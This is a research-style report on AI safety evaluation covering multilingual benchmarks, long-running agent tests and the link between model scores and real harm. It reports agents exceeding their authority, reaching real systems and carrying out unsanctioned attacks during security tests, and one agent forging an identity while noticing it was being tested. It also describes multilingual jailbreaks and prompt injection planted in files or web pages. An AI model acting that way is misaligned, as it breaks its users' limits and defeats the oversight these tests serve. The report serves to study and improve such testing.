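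Tattle also advised MLCommons on which Indian languages to add. *Analysis of Indic Language Capabilities in LLMs* (2025) recommends Hindi, Bengali, Marathi, Telugu and Tamil, the five most widely spoken, because models handle them well. Odia has more speakers than Malayalam but was not recommended because models do worse in it. The paper acknowledges that a language models handle badly may have many users and more potential for harm. Some models can do badly even in a recommended language. In the joint exercise, one Telugu reply about a person's parents was mostly gibberish and switched into English to discuss Reese Witherspoon.

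Masakhane's study of African languages has produced less. It was meant to examine how well models perform in each language and what governments and local groups were already doing. MLCommons lists the draft report as forthcoming, and a final version doesn't seem to have appeared. According to MLCommons, the main obstacle is that too few models and judges can handle the languages. The languages with the weakest tools could therefore wait longest for a test that might reveal how weak those tools are.

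Others have built benchmarks without MLCommons. The *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark* from GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, contains 4,216 adversarial prompts that 307 people contributed through Zindi, an African data-science platform. tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages* reports that the benchmark was published on 29 July 2026 and that its languages include Swahili, Hausa and Yoruba. Some prompts mix languages. Contributors were looking for failures, and organisers kept about a tenth of more than 42,000 attempts, so the benchmark is better evidence of which failures can occur than of how often they occur.

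UbuntuGuard, another African test, is based on questions written by 155 specialists in different fields. Gaikwad cites its findings that English-centred benchmarks overstate how safe models are in other languages, and that safety filters perform much worse on prompts fully adapted to African languages.

South Asian tests vary in how local they are. *IndicSafe* (2026) covers 12 languages, but its prompts were written in English and then translated by native speakers. Its annotators could use Google Translate if needed and were told to label a reply unsafe if it seemed 60% likely to be. Some models refused too much and others let unsafe content through, so a single correction for "South Asian languages" wouldn't work. *Inspect India Evals* has more local subjects but scores a refusal as correct on all 200 prompts, so it can't detect a model that refuses everything in Hindi or one that gives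 a Hindi speaker bad medical advice.

Singapore's IMDA invited more than 350 people from nine Asian countries to look for stereotypes in AI models' responses in regional languages. They got models to produce over 1,000, including some that particular communities would recognise more readily than outsiders.

### Severe misuse or everyday harm

IMDA's exercise was about stereotypes, but the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) is about attackers who seek help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons or advanced cyberattacks. The Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, is concerned that an attacker whom a model refuses in English will try again in a language where the safeguards are weaker. The attacker doesn't need to speak that language, since software can translate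 the request and the reply.

According to the brief, an attacker can translate a harmful request, mix languages in one prompt, or write one language in another's script, such as Hindi in Roman letters. The attacker can also put foreign-language instructions in a web page or document that an agent reads. Cultural references can disguise a request even when the model understands every word.

For these risks, the Forum wants tests to measure uplift, the extra help a model gives. This requires a baseline in each language, because a fact that is easy to find in English may be hard to find in Khmer. An answer that would be low-risk elsewhere could give real help in a country with few controls on biological materials. English-only tests might also underestimate what a model knows, since some technical literature exists only in other languages.

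The Forum accepts that nobody can test all 7,000 or so languages in depth. It suggests full tests for a few priority languages, basic tests for more, and a minimum level of safety for the rest. Jailbreak tests should cover more languages than other tests do, because an attacker can use a language that hardly any customers speak. The Forum also wants developers to check judges separately in each language and report results by language instead of as one average.

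These tests would be hard to staff because reviewers need to know both the language and the science. The prompts may be too dangerous to send to an ordinary translation service, and export controls may limit who can see them. The Forum therefore favours private tests with restricted access, and sees public institutes as natural partners because they can recruit local experts and provide secure facilities.

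People who put everyday harm first would choose different tests. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) asks funders to pay for native-speaker data on scams, coercion and grooming, which barely exists outside a few languages. It also asks them to fund shared test sets that communities own and no single vendor controls. Chair (2026), in *The value of inclusion of African Languages in AI*, treats weaker medical answers in African languages as a safety problem in themselves. Tech Policy Press's *A multilingual paradigm for AI created by all for all* suggests testing a reproductive-health chatbot in Tagalog with questions that reflect conditions in the Philippines. In these cases the person at risk is usually the speaker of the language, who may not have an attacker's skill or an English version to use instead.

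The two approaches would spend money on different languages. An attacker looks for the language with the weakest safeguards, so the Forum needs at least a shallow check of many languages. A woman in Kano who asks about a medicine in Hausa needs a thorough test of Hausa, and it doesn't matter to her whether the safeguards hold in Icelandic. A test for weapons help also wouldn't measure whether the model gave her the right dose.

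Neither side has much direct evidence on the harms it cares about most. The Forum cites the joint exercise, but none of the exercise's five categories covered weapons of mass destruction. Poor language skills may also protect against this kind of misuse, since a model that can't write coherent Telugu is unlikely to explain a difficult synthesis in it. An uplift test, unlike a count of refusals, would show whether the attacker gets anything useful. On the other side, *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* draws mostly on research about hate speech and English dialects, and it reports almost no new measurements on scams or grooming.

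Both sides want prompts written by native speakers and judges checked by native speakers. A shared programme could recruit those people once and use them for both purposes, though not for every topic. A journalist who can recognise a Hausa scam can check a judge's verdicts on fraud, but would need a virologist's help to check its verdicts on virology.

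## Whether short tests predict the behaviour of long-running agents

An agent may work for hours, editing files, sending messages and spending money, but safety tests are usually much shorter. In the few experiments that vary the length of a run, agents generally do more harm when they have more turns. The safest models in short runs tend to stay the safest in longer ones, but these experiments cover only about ten to twenty turns. No shared test yet measures how safely an agent behaves over hours or days of ordinary work.

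### Agents in the third joint exercise

The Network's third joint testing exercise, in 2025, examined agents instead of chatbots. Singapore's institute led one of its two strands, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK's led the other, on cybersecurity (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*).

For the fraud and leakage strand, the institutes prepared 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Two anonymous models, a larger closed one and a smaller open one, attempted each task once. The tools were simulated, so an agent could appear to transfer money or send an email without affecting anyone. Most of the tasks came from public benchmarks, including some written for chatbots.

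| Kind of task | Example | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user asks for something harmful | Find a fake passport | The agent refuses outright | The agent does some or all of it |
| The request is harmless, but a file or web page contains a malicious instruction | Read a file that tells the agent to send the user's money to someone else | The agent ignores or refuses the instruction | The agent follows some or all of it, or refuses the harmless request |
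| The request is harmless but vague, or carries a hidden risk | Post the tweets in a file, one of which contains a password | The agent finishes safely or asks for clarification | The agent acts unsafely, refuses, or can't work the tools |

The larger model passed about 46% of the tasks on average, with results from about 33% to 57% depending on the language. The smaller one passed about 23%, with results from about 14% to 35%. In the earlier exercise on conversations, the two models averaged 85.1% and 73.7%, and the best results reached about 99%.

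The two exercises behind this apparently dramatic drop aren't strictly comparable, because they used different models, subjects, languages and numbers of prompts. They also defined a pass differently. A chatbot's reply only had to be safe and relevant, while an agent could fail some of the new tasks through lack of skill alone. Agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks in English. Some of these failures were the testers' fault. For example, a simulated GitHub search tool didn't accept search terms that work on the real site.

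Annotators could also mark a task as impossible to judge, and the published formula still includes such tasks in the total. A 23% pass rate therefore doesn't mean that the agent caused harm in the other 77% of tasks.

Other flaws may have made the agents look safer than they were. When a web page contained a malicious instruction, agents sometimes copied it as ordinary text instead of obeying it, but they might have obeyed a more realistic instruction.

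Results in English were slightly better overall, at about 40%, but only because of the larger model. Seah and colleagues found no consistent pattern across languages. South Korea's institute also tested six other models and found that larger ones generally passed more often. The exception was a large model that did worse than its smaller version on fraud, possibly because a judge model mislabelled the results.

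The exercise is reasonable evidence that a model's safety as a chatbot poorly predicts its safety as an agent, but it didn't compare long runs with short ones.

### What judges miss in an agent's record

Grading an agent requires reading its whole trajectory. Two judge models did this, and human annotators checked their verdicts. One judge disagreed with the annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, which summarises both strands, gives averages of about 23% and 28%. In the conversational exercise, which used a different judge, disagreement did not exceed 18.9% in any language.

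The judges were usually too lenient, though in Mandarin both judges were stricter than the annotators. One task was to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the judges classed this as a harmless request. Some agents started a harmful task and then paused to ask a question. Annotators failed them for what they had already done, but some judges passed them because the task was unfinished. In another case, a judge correctly identified that the agent had begun the task but still labelled the result an outright refusal.

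Human annotators had trouble too, sometimes reaching different verdicts on the same trajectory. Some tasks were themselves ambiguous. For example, it was unclear whether an agent should be allowed to send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it.

Longer runs would make grading harder, since one harmful step may be hidden among hundreds of ordinary ones. *ATBench* (2026) offers 1,000 long trajectories for testing whether judge models can find the risks in them, so it doesn't measure how often agents misbehave.

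### How settings affect the results

In the cybersecurity strand, the institutes studied how a test's settings affect its results. Testers from the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office gave two open models 119 hacking puzzles from two benchmarks, Cybench and Intercode, with ten attempts at each. Changing the agents' instructions or removing a tool made little difference. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, reduced one model's success, although the full report and the UK's summary differ on which one.

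The testers allowed longer runs by doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (the pieces of words that models read and write), but the agents solved almost no extra tasks. One model reached the token limit in about 81% of its failures on Cybench, the harder benchmark, while the other tended to give up early. UK AISI notes that more capable models might make better use of the extra tokens.

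Repeating the tasks made a bigger difference. On Intercode, one model solved 45 of the 79 tasks on some attempts but not on others, and the other did so on 39. The agents in the fraud and leakage strand had only one attempt per task, which means many of those results could have been different on another attempt.

### What a longer run adds

The length of a test matters partly because a longer run gives an agent more chances to do something wrong. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in 35 simulated work scenarios, in areas such as finance and software operations, often with a user who kept pressing for something the rules forbade. It measured how often the agent broke the rules when given one turn, four turns, eight turns or a full run, which averaged 14.7 turns. The table shows the results for five of the models.

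| Model | 1 turn | 4 turns | 8 turns | Full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2% | 5% | 8% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 11% | 17% | 22% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 18% | 35% | 47% | 58% |

A one-turn test would have found nothing wrong with GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 4.6. But apart from models that tied at one turn, the 13 models ranked in the same order after one turn as after the full run. A buyer could have chosen the right model from the short test but would have badly underestimated how often that model would fail.

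As in a long conversation, extra turns would raise these figures even if the agents stayed just as careful. Asif and colleagues call their findings preliminary, and 15 turns is still a short task for an agent.

Some kinds of failure depend much more than others on how long an agent runs. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) ran the same 180 scenarios with a limit of four turns and then ten. With the higher limit, the unsafe rate rose from 62.9% to 80.0% for problems that build up over many steps, stayed at 62.9% for agents drifting away from their original objective, and rose only from 30.9% to 35.5% across 14 other kinds of risk. A short test may therefore be good enough for some risks.

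A long run also fills the agent's context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once. The software that runs the agent may then replace older text with a summary, which may leave out an instruction such as "confirm before acting". Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, cite real incidents in which agents lost instructions this way and then took destructive actions. They found no benchmark that tests for this loss of instructions. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tries to separate the effect of more steps from the effect of more text, but it concerns reliability, not safety.

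Over a long job, an agent also comes across more things it could change, and users rarely list everything that is off limits. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) tests whether agents do things nobody authorised while completing a harmless task. A review, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), summarises the results of about 7,500 runs. Anthropic's Claude Code exceeded its authority in 0.0% of runs when the prompt stated what it was authorised to do, and in 17.1% when the researchers removed that statement. A test that spells out the limits can therefore make an agent look more careful than it would be with an ordinary user.

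*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) covers similar failures but limits each run to five minutes and 35 turns. It may therefore miss failures that emerge over days or across repeated sessions, a limitation stated in the paper.

Side effects can take time to show. Suppose an agent has to free up disk space and deletes an old backup. Everything works until someone needs the backup three days later. A test that ended when the disk had enough space would record a success.

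Long jobs may also involve several agents, which can pass mistakes or private data to each other. Li and colleagues describe a benchmark, AgentLeak, in which checking only the final output missed 41.7% of privacy violations. None of the nine benchmarks they found for groups of agents tests how one agent's failure spreads to the others.

Finally, an agent may realise it is being tested. In the joint exercise, one agent invented a fake identity, used it to apply for a US social security number, and then described the whole thing as a simulation that people should use responsibly. In English, Seah and colleagues noticed at least two cases of such awareness for the larger model and five for the smaller one. A longer run gives an agent more opportunities to notice that a tool doesn't behave like the real thing, and if it notices, its behaviour becomes a poor guide to what it would do in real work.

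### What 40 agent benchmarks leave out

A May 2026 survey by Li and colleagues covers 40 agent safety benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026. In 34 of them, agents work in a sandbox, an isolated environment that often has simplified tools. Four use containers, in which agents run real software on an isolated system, one uses live websites, and one uses a language model to imitate the tools.

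None of the 40 surveyed benchmarks systematically measures how safety degrades over extended interaction. Li and colleagues propose following each agent for at least ten sessions to see whether its behaviour drifts or it keeps applying outdated rules. BLINDSPOT and ForesightSafety-SAGE, which came out after the survey's search ended, vary the number of turns but don't follow an agent through days of work.

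The survey also found that 24 of the benchmarks measure only safety, so an agent that refused every request could get a perfect score. This problem would be worse in a long test, where an agent could stay safe by giving up early.

More realistic tests seem to find more problems. OpenAgentSafety, which uses real tools in containers, found unsafe behaviour in 50% to 86% of its risky tasks. ToolEmu, which imitates tools, found failures in 23.9%. Li and colleagues see a systematic bias in this difference, but the two benchmarks use different tasks, and the ToolEmu figure is for the safest agent it tested.

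Li and colleagues also checked whether short agent tests predict each other. They compared 12 models on four benchmarks and measured the agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W:

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

Here m is the number of benchmarks, n is the number of models, and S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's rank total and the average total. W is 1 if all the rankings are identical, and four random rankings would give about 0.25 on average. Li and colleagues got 0.10, using the 11 models that had completed every benchmark.

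This suggests that short tests can't predict even each other's results, but there are two reasons for caution. The benchmarks cover three different risks, so a model could reasonably do well on one and badly on another. One of them, InjecAgent, also contributed almost nothing, because its attacks never succeeded against 10 of the 11 models.

The results from AgentDojo, which tests resistance to the same kind of attack as InjecAgent, are also odd. Its attacks succeeded every time against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Grok 4.20, the worst of the 11 on the other three benchmarks, was the safest. Li and colleagues think this is because highly capable agents follow every instruction, including malicious ones. But the rankings would agree much better if the AgentDojo scores were reversed. The paper contains no evidence that the scores were reversed by mistake, but someone should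 rerun the test before anyone relies on the result.

### The shortage of long tasks

Long tests need long tasks, which are scarce. METR, a nonprofit research group, has one of the best-known collections. Its researchers estimate each model's time horizon, which is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. They measure length by how long the task takes a skilled person. An agent may be much faster, so a 16-hour task doesn't necessarily take it 16 hours.

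METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a suite of 228 tasks, of which 31 take people eight hours or longer, up from 14 in the previous version. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five of the 228 take 16 hours or longer. An agent that succeeded once at each of those five could still have a true failure rate of up to about 45% on similar tasks, at the 95% confidence level.

This suite soon became too easy for the best models, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called it "nearly saturated". *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. With so few hard tasks left, the estimates also depended more on how METR analysed the data. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting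 one mistake lowered recent models' estimated time horizons by up to 20%.

METR has since added longer tasks, but some of them need people to score them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) gives an update on what public models can do in AI research. Some of the new tasks would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and some are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were weaker on tasks that required judgement than on coding. One task was to design a new AI evaluation, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the models' designs useful.

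METR's tasks also measure ability, not safety. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own list of ways the original tasks differ from real work: a program can grade every task, none involves other agents, and very few punish mistakes. The tasks therefore leave out much of what could make a long run dangerous.

The benchmark's tasks may be too tidy to measure even ability accurately. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that agents can manage only much shorter tasks in real work than the benchmark suggests.

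The nonprofit METR skips some new models because its capacity is limited, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

### What the UK institute tests alone

UK AISI has built longer security tests than those in the joint exercise. These "cyber ranges" are simulated computer networks that an agent has to attack from beginning to end. UK AISI built them because hacking puzzles test skills one at a time, while real attacks link dozens of steps and can take experts hours, days or weeks.

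One range, called The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. It has 32 steps and about 20 machines, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The other, Cooling Tower, imitates an industrial control system and has seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

In May 2026, UK AISI reported that a new version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones, a 32-step range, in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, a seven-step range, in 3 of 10. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. Cooling Tower was harder despite having fewer steps, so the number of steps is a poor measure of a test's difficulty.

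These results also allow a rough comparison between short and long tests. On isolated hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than Mythos Preview, though The Decoder notes that the gap was within the margin of error. Mythos Preview succeeded twice as often as GPT-5.5 on the 32-step range, but that result came from a newer version of Mythos Preview, and with ten attempts each, the difference could easily be chance.

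The ranges measure whether an agent can complete an attack on a network when that is its assigned task. As UK AISI acknowledges, they have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so a success shows that a model could break into a small, poorly defended network. A security institute needs to know that, but a company that wants an agent to tidy up its customer records needs to know whether the agent will stick to those records.

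Testing only ability can miss large differences in restraint between agents. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell and Harley, 2026) gave agents 30 security tasks that they could complete only by going beyond the permitted scope. Each task had one version that stated the limits and one that did not. Without stated limits, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 10 percentage points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6. With them, it was 35.6 points better at respecting the limits.

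### Agents that went beyond the test

In 2026 several agents took unauthorised actions during tests. OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that agents in their security evaluations had reached real organisations' systems. UK AISI published an incident report about an agent's unsanctioned behaviour during one of the institute's routine cyber tests.

These agents were taking part in security tests, so the incidents don't show how often an agent would misbehave while doing office work. But they are good evidence that test conditions matter, because the same action may be harmless in a sealed simulation and do real damage when the agent can reach outside systems.

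In September UK AISI reported on a test of behaviour as well as ability, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The following month the institute described how it had changed the security of its evaluations and what it still had to do. A shared test of long-running agents would need similar protection. Real software and outside connections would make the test more realistic but the agents harder to contain.

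## Whether model tests predict harm to people and institutions

Few studies compare a chatbot's scores on model tests with what happens when people use it. The limited evidence shows that these tests can make a system look either safer or riskier than it is in use. Trials with human participants are good at measuring quick effects on individuals, such as a change of opinion, but worse at measuring slow effects and effects on institutions.

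### From an answer to a harm

If a man asks a chatbot how to find out where a woman lives, several things have to happen before she comes to harm, and each requires a different kind of evidence.

| Question | Evidence that could answer it |
|---|---|
| How often do people ask this? | Records of real conversations |
| Who asks, and why? | Surveys, or the rest of the conversation |
| Does the model answer? | A model test |
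| Does the answer add anything to what a search engine gives? | A comparison of people with and without the chatbot |
| What does the person do next? | A trial, or records from police, hospitals or courts |
| Whom else does it affect? | Studies of people who never used the chatbot |

A refusal test covers only the third row. An expert who reads the answer can make a reasonable guess at the fourth. Of the 210 benchmarks Yu and colleagues reviewed, 143 use only single-turn exchanges, so they end before the man's second question.

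Refusing can also do harm. The woman herself might ask how someone could find her address, so that she can have it removed from public records. A model would get the same mark for refusing to help her as for refusing to help him.

### Weighting failures by how often people ask

Yu and colleagues' formula, which multiplies the share of requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are, combines the first row of the table with the third. Their figures for Claude 3 Haiku, which dates from 2024, illustrate the method but say little about current chatbots. The misprinted result for sexual content is one of two in the paper's main table that don't match the formula. An appendix gives the refusal rates for violence and sexual content the other way round, and its results do match. The main table therefore seems to have put both the refusal rates and the results for these two categories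 in the wrong rows. Recalculating from each set of rates gives the following numbers of unrefused requests per 100,000 queries:

| Category | Prevalence | Refusal rate (main table) | Unrefused | Refusal rate (appendix) | Unrefused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.05% | 97.8% | 1.1 | 97.8% | 1.1 |
| Hate | 0.14% | 95.1% | 6.9 | 95.1% | 6.9 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.79% | 80.6% | 153 | 84.8% | 120 |
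| Sexual content | 5.93% | 84.8% | 901 | 80.6% | 1,150 |

The appendix's rates lead to much the same conclusion. The model's rate of failing to refuse is about nine times as high for sexual requests as for requests about self-harm. Sexual requests are also about 119 times as common, so the model would fail to refuse roughly 1,000 times as many of them.

The prevalences come from WildChat, whose users may not be typical, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. The refusal rates come from AIR 2024, a benchmark whose prompts were mostly written by a language model and then reviewed by people. The formula assumes that real requests resemble these prompts, but someone who mentions self-harm to a chatbot may want comfort rather than a method, and a flat refusal could be the worst reply.

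Weighting by use also mixes a model's safety with its popularity. Yu and colleagues built a small trial benchmark on American teenagers' mental health. They calculated each chatbot's burden of potential harm by multiplying its estimated number of conversations by the severity of the problem and the shortcomings of its replies. In scenarios about suicide attempts that cause injury, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both fell below the standard for a good reply 12.5% of the time. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol's estimated burden was about 14 times as large, mainly because the researchers put ChatGPT's share of users at 59% and Claude's at 3%.

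Dividing the burden by the number of conversations reverses the order, giving about 0.34 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 5. A regulator deciding which company to look at first would want the total, while a parent choosing a chatbot would want the figure per conversation. Neither figure measures how many teenagers came to harm. Both rely on a judge model's grades of the replies, which exactly matched an expert's on 77% of a sample of 30.

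### Following a failure as far as a court

Harm from copyright infringement is easier to estimate this way because courts put a price on it. Yu and colleagues considered a hypothetical chatbot with 1,000 daily users, each sending ten queries a day, and estimated the damages that would result from its failures.

| Step | Estimate | Running total per year |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 10,000 a day | 3.65 million |
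| Queries that resemble a jailbreak | 1% | 36,500 |
| Jailbreaks that get a copyright-infringing answer | 0.6% | 219 |
| Infringing answers that lead to a lawsuit | 0.2% | 0.44 |
| Typical damages | $31,591 | about $13,800 |

Yu and colleagues round each step to a power of ten and arrive at about $10,000. Only the 0.6% comes from a safety benchmark, HarmBench, and the other estimates are much rougher. They had no figure for the share of jailbreaks that concern copyright, so they used all jailbreaks. The 0.2% is the ratio of American copyright lawsuits to takedown notices, which is only loosely related to what a chatbot writes. A few awards in the millions would raise the average well above $31,591. Adding thousands of prompts to HarmBench would make the 0.6% more precise but hardly improve the final figure.

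Some safety researchers object to multiplying probabilities in this way at all. Yu and colleagues cite Dobbe's argument that AI failures arise from interactions between people and systems rather than from random failures of parts. They reply that the same is true of nuclear power and aviation, where engineers still use such estimates to compare orders of magnitude and then add a safety margin.

Multiplying the averages for each step between a chatbot's answer and actual harm can be defended as a rough estimate, but the steps affect each other. The people most determined to get a dangerous answer may also be the most likely to use it, and they can try another chatbot if the first one refuses. Multiplying averages would then understate the harm from each failure and overstate the benefit of each refusal.

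Yu and colleagues also suggest treating a benchmark's failure rate as the minimum risk in real use. This doesn't always hold, since GPT-5.2 Instant was safer in a long conversation with a deluded user than in a one-turn test.

### What users add

In a trial by Bean and colleagues, chatbots did well on medical cases by themselves, but members of the public who used the chatbots did not. A patient could, for example, leave out an important symptom or fail to recognise the right suggestion among several. A test that gives the model a complete case history and grades its answer would not detect either problem.

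Loneliness is harder to study because it develops over weeks. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a format (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and a type of conversation (personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice). Four of the researchers worked at OpenAI.

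After adjustment for time spent with the chatbot, people who used either voice ended up slightly less lonely than people who used text, and people who discussed personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those with a free choice of topic. But the type of chatbot also affected how long people talked. They averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text and 6.16 with the expressive voice. Adjusting for time therefore removes part of whatever effect the voice had, so even these randomised comparisons are hard to interpret.

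More attention has gone to the finding that people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier at the end, saw less of other people and depended more on the chatbot. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but they did not assign anyone to use it more, so people who were getting lonelier for other reasons may have talked to it longer. Average loneliness also fell slightly over the four weeks, but the study had no group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain the drop.

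*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared people who talked to a companion chatbot for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks with a control group that played word games. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health, but the chatbot users reported more desire to connect with other people after one and two weeks.

An earlier study, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), measured loneliness directly after each session and got a more positive result. It reports that people felt less lonely after talking to a chatbot each day for a week, and were significantly less lonely than a control group on four of the seven days. Both findings can be true, because a pleasant chat can cheer someone up for an evening without changing how lonely they are a month later. A shared trial would have to set in advance when to measure loneliness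 and what to compare the chatbot with. Otherwise, each developer could choose the design that suited its product.

Fang and colleagues found that people's loneliness at the start of the study best predicted their loneliness at the end. A fixed set of prompts is the same for every user, so it can't show which users a chatbot is likely to leave worse off.

### Persuasion, tested by a public institute

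The UK AI Security Institute already does some work with human participants. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) covers four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Several of the researchers, including Hackenburg, work at both the institute and the University of Oxford.

In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, with a person or an AI system that tried to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with GPT-4o about a nonpolitical topic. The researchers offered prizes of up to £1,000 to the better human persuaders, let the debaters choose the issues, and paid them to prepare. For the second experiment, 43 of the 56 debaters returned after two four-hour sessions with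 a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

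In another experiment, AI raised more than three times as much real money for Save the Children as professional canvassers did, so its advantage isn't limited to questionnaire answers.

A model that writes arguments for a policy when asked would pass a refusal test, because the request is legitimate and answering it breaks no rule. The risk depends on who uses this ability and on whom, since the same ability could help a charity, a political campaign or a fraudster.

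In the experiments, the effect also depended on the length and speed of the AI's replies. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, with a margin of error of less than two points either way. Limiting reply length in a product might therefore reduce the risk more than changing the model would.

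Trials have linked persuasion to the amount of information a model delivers, so later models could be tested with fewer trials. A program could measure that amount in each new release, and researchers could repeat the trial occasionally to check that the link still holds. The program's score would then have some known relation to effects on people, which few safety scores have.

The AI shifted opinion by about 13 points among people who had agreed to a conversation, but this result does not predict the effect on an election. Many voters would never start such a conversation, and rival campaigns could use equally good systems. To estimate that effect, researchers would need to know who gets the messages, who replies and what the other side does.

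### NIST's three-level pilot

ARIA, the Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI programme at the US standards agency NIST, tested the same systems with and without people. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, describe a pilot with seven applications from five organisations. It had three levels:

- **Model testing** used a fixed set of prompts.
- **Red teaming** asked people to break the application's guardrails, the rules on what it should and should not reveal.
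- **Field testing** asked people to use the application for an ordinary task and then fill in a questionnaire.

The tasks were harmless substitutes for riskier ones. An application that had to discuss a television series without giving away the plot stood in for one that guards private or dangerous information. A meal planner that had to respect people's diets stood in for applications where personalisation carries risks such as bias, and a travel planner stood in for those that might state falsehoods confidently. An application also broke the rules if it withheld information it was meant to give, so it couldn't do well by refusing everything.

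NIST (2025) published example scores for three applications, on a scale from 0 to 10 where higher means riskier.

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

The travel planner and the television guide looked safer in model testing than in field testing, while the meal planner looked much riskier. NIST warns against comparing one application with another, because each did a different task. The model tests also used only three prompts about television, eight about meals and five about travel. One of the meal prompts asked for hamburgers and hot dogs "the more raw, the better", which few people would request. The gaps may reflect an odd choice of prompts as much as the absence of people in model testing, so they show that the two kinds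 of testing can disagree but not how often.

In field testing, people also disagreed about the meal planner's risk. It scored 2.03 based on the testers' own answers and 3.56 based on ratings by trained annotators who read the conversations. A tester may enjoy a recipe without noticing an unsuitable ingredient, so a user's satisfaction is weak evidence that an answer is safe. In the uncalibrated labels, annotators could not tell whether an application had broken its guardrails in 111 of 741 judgements.

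NIST combines the results in a measurement tree (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025, *Branching Out*), which has the raw ratings at the bottom and summarises them level by level. The result depends heavily on how the ratings are summarised. Ratings of 1 and 3 have the same average as ratings of 2 and 2, but a rule that takes the highest rating would treat the first pair as riskier. In the pilot's examples, each application's overall score equals the worst score from its three levels of testing, so the meal planner's 6.30 comes entirely from those eight prompts.

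The tree also doesn't always produce a ranking. One application ranks above another only if it does at least as well at every point in the tree, so two applications with different weaknesses stay unranked. Greenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the method is better for describing systems than for comparing them until it can handle uncertainty. That makes it more useful to a developer looking for faults than to a buyer. ARIA is also not meant to certify products, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*.

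*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes ARIA's public red teaming, which took place in September and October 2024 and was open to any adult living in the United States. That October, about 40 researchers at a two-day event in Virginia found 139 new ways to break AI systems. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* says that the results of this event were never published.

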